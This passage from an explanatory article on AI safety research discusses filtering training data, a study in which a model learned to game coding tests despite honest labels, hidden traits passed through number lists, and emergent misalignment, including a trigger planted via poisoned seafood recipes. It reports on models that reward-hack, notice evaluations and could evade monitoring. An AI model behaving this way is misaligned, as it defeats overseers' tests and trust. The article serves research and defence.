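*Alignment Pretraining* gives this worry some support. In many of the good examples, the AI considers the harmful option, explains what is wrong with it and chooses otherwise. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI systems facing serious choices, and before later training it scored worse than the unfiltered model on a personality test for traits such as psychopathy. The researchers think it had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random. But neither result shows whether a filtered model would be worse at spotting another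 model's lies or at helping someone study them.

Defenders of filtering can reply that developers don't have to remove the whole subject, because a model can learn what deception is without learning which test is designed to detect it. According to Transformer, Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that a model that hasn't read about security measures would have to work out how to evade them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Redwood found that in some tests Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that it was being tested less than 10% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested over 80% of the time. Redwood thought this was probably because the newer model had seen similar tests in training.

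Tice and colleagues also see a case for removing details of how people monitor a model's reasoning. When a trusted researcher needed the removed papers for safety research, a developer could supply them to the model, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed for biology. Removing the papers from the training data wouldn't stop a model with web search from finding them.

Developers could also keep the stories and label them as good or bad during pretraining, much as Maini and colleagues inserted warning tags into harmful passages. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic text, whereas a model trained with labels may learn to recognise bad examples that nobody labelled.

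### Cheating learned from honest answers

Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task properly. A program that is supposed to find the smallest of three numbers might instead check for the numbers used in the test and print the expected answer. A developer who trains a model on another model's outputs would want to remove examples like this.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether that would be enough. They used programming problems that came with several tests, one of which was wrong. One problem gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, so only a program that cheated could pass every test. The experiment had four steps:

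1. Tell GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if it has to write special cases for the wrong ones. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. Generate ten answers to each problem and keep only an honest one. After a language model and a person had checked them, 146 examples remained.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on these answers, but leave out the instruction to cheat.
4. Test it on new problems of the same kind.

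The model cheated more after fine-tuning, even though its training data contained no programs that cheated. When the researchers trained the model on the same answers but kept the instruction to cheat, it cheated less.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one passage, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test and then wrote the correct program. Training on that example made the model more likely to think about workarounds, and it didn't always reject them.

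The language model might also have missed a few dishonest programs, but this is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers checked many of the 146 answers by hand and removed two or three that the language model had missed. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge which one cheated.

Among other OpenAI models, training on the same answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. If a model already considers cheating often, examples in which it decides against cheating may still be an improvement. In every model, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it in.

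Azarbal and colleagues also reported that training on their honest answers led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that all cheated. However, the ordinary training kept the instruction to cheat, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to, which makes the comparison less striking. They found the effect in only one kind of task, and they don't think it explains why commercial models cheat today.

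A filter that checks only final answers would have missed everything that mattered in this dataset. It could also check the reasoning, but removing every mention of a test would discard a lot of careful work, since good programmers think about tests too. A developer could instead reject all text written under an instruction to misbehave, even if the result looks good. That requires a record of how each example was made, which web text doesn't have.

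### A favourite animal passed on through numbers

A trait can also spread through text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models to find out when the effect occurs.

Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discarded replies containing anything but numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 examples. The researchers fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those examples without telling it about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

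The original Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its standard instructions, and in up to 97.9% when the researchers used ChatGPT's name in the instructions for both training and testing. The count is slightly inflated because software searched for the letters "wolf", and these students often named the wolverine.

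In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, described a similar result with owls. A change in the teacher's animal preferences slightly alters the numbers it writes, and a student trained to write those numbers partly acquires the same preferences. The effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model.

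### Why a shared starting model matters

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. They determine its answers to two kinds of question:

number answer = 3a + b

liking for owls = a + 2b

Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.1 and b to 0.2. The teacher's liking for owls becomes 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and its number answer shifts from 0 to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

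The student starts with both parameters at 0 and trains only to give the teacher's number answer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the answer, so a rises three times as much as b. When a reaches 0.15 and b reaches 0.05, the student's number answer is 0.5, the same as the teacher's. Its liking for owls is now 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, half of the teacher's, though its training included no questions about owls.

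The same argument works for a model with any number of parameters, provided the changes are small. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be a table of how much each number answer responds to each parameter. The teacher's number answers shift by JΔ. A student that takes one training step of size η towards those answers changes its parameters by:

student's change = η × JᵀJΔ

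The dot product measures whether two changes point in a similar direction. For the student and the teacher it is:

student's change · Δ = η × |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher learned its trait in one small step of gradient descent, the student's step can't make the student worse at the task the teacher was trained on, whether that was favoring owls or deceiving people.

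The guarantee fails if the student starts from a different model, because the same parameter then has a different effect. Suppose the student's liking for owls were a − 3b instead. Learning the same number answer would give 0.15 − 0.15 = 0, so the student would not pick up the trait.

But the argument doesn't establish how strong the effect will be. It covers one small training step, while real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, whereas Nief and colleagues used an instruction to give their teacher the trait and left its parameters unchanged.

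### When the hidden trait disappears

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on how they fine-tuned the student. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here W₀ is a table of the model's original parameters, B and A are two much smaller tables, and α controls the size of the correction. The rank, r, sets how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 65,500.

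With Qwen's standard instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For other animals, the effect peaked at other ranks, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. One possible explanation is that a student with enough capacity can learn the number patterns directly, without copying the preference behind them, but the researchers don't know why only some runs pick up the trait.

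The instructions at the start of the conversation mattered just as much. The next table shows how often student models trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves.

| Instructions during fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no instructions | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

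A student that learned the trait while told it was Qwen mostly lost it when told it was ChatGPT. Its remaining score of 19.9% may not come from the hidden signal, since a student trained with no instructions scored almost the same when told it was ChatGPT. Switching off the LoRA correction only where the model processed the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

This makes accidental transmission less likely than the first reports suggested. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. Still, the paper's title is stronger than its experiments can support. The most consistent results in the original study came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Evans told Qureshi that similar effects occur in tiny neural networks. Commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA, so an effect limited to it would still matter in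 practice.

The wolf data had no missed examples in the usual sense, because a person could read all 10,000 lists and find nothing about wolves. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues found the signal depends on the few places where the biased teacher would write a different digit from an ordinary model, and that excluding those digits from training removed the effect. A developer could filter out those digits, but only with a clean version of the teacher for comparison.

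The simplest precaution is to avoid training a model on text from a suspect model of the same family. This is inconvenient because companies often train a small model on the answers of their own larger one. It may also not be enough when some of what the model shouldn't learn is explicit in the text, as it was in the reasoning in Azarbal's dataset, since a model from another family could presumably learn that too.

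### A few bad examples that change the whole model

A filter can also fail by missing some openly bad examples, and training on these can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model on programming answers that contained hidden security flaws. The model went on to deceive users, give malicious advice and sometimes praise the Nazis, none of which was in the training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

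Evans's explanation to Qureshi was that training changes the character the model is playing. An assistant that secretly writes dangerous code but is kind and honest about everything else would be a very odd character, and few like it appear in the pretraining text. A generally malicious character fits the examples just as well and is much more common there. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans doesn't consider the change of character a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

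If the character comes from pretraining, better pretraining text might prevent the change. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on millions of examples of well-behaved AI. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, one of that model's answers was that it would impose absolute censorship if it ruled the world. Neither removing stories of hostile AI nor adding better ones consistently protected the models against later fine-tuning on a small set of bad examples.

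Harmless training examples can also make a model misbehave. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite soup and a liking for Wagner. All of them were true of Adolf Hitler, though none mentioned him or politics. The model began to give its name as Adolf Hitler and to talk about expanding Germany's territory. A filter that judged each example separately would have kept all 90, because each is harmless on its own.

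A few such facts together can identify one person. If each fact fitted one person in ten, independently of the others, ten of them would together fit one person in ten billion, and only about eight billion people are alive. To catch this, a filter would have to assess the dataset as a whole and draw on as much historical knowledge as the model has. Evans's team got a similar result with early US presidents, whom a human reviewer might know much less about.

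Mixing bad examples with good ones doesn't reliably prevent the bad ones from affecting the model either. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on recipes that were mostly normal, except that every recipe with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. The resulting model behaved well unless someone mentioned the sea. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked about making money in the maritime industry.

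The pattern of a filter's mistakes therefore matters as well as their number. Filters tend to miss the same kinds of example repeatedly. A safety filter that couldn't detect poisonous fish dishes would leave a small group of bad examples all on one subject, much like the seafood recipes. The invented biology filter in the first section left only one dangerous document in about 1,900, but even that few might affect a model's character if they were similar enough.

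Developers could try to repair the model afterwards, but Qureshi reports that the usual remedies can hide the problem. Evans's team tried further training on good examples, and prompts that gave the model an innocent reason for the bad examples. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but often misbehaved again when a question resembled the original training data. An evaluator who didn't know about the fish recipes would have little reason to ask about shipping.
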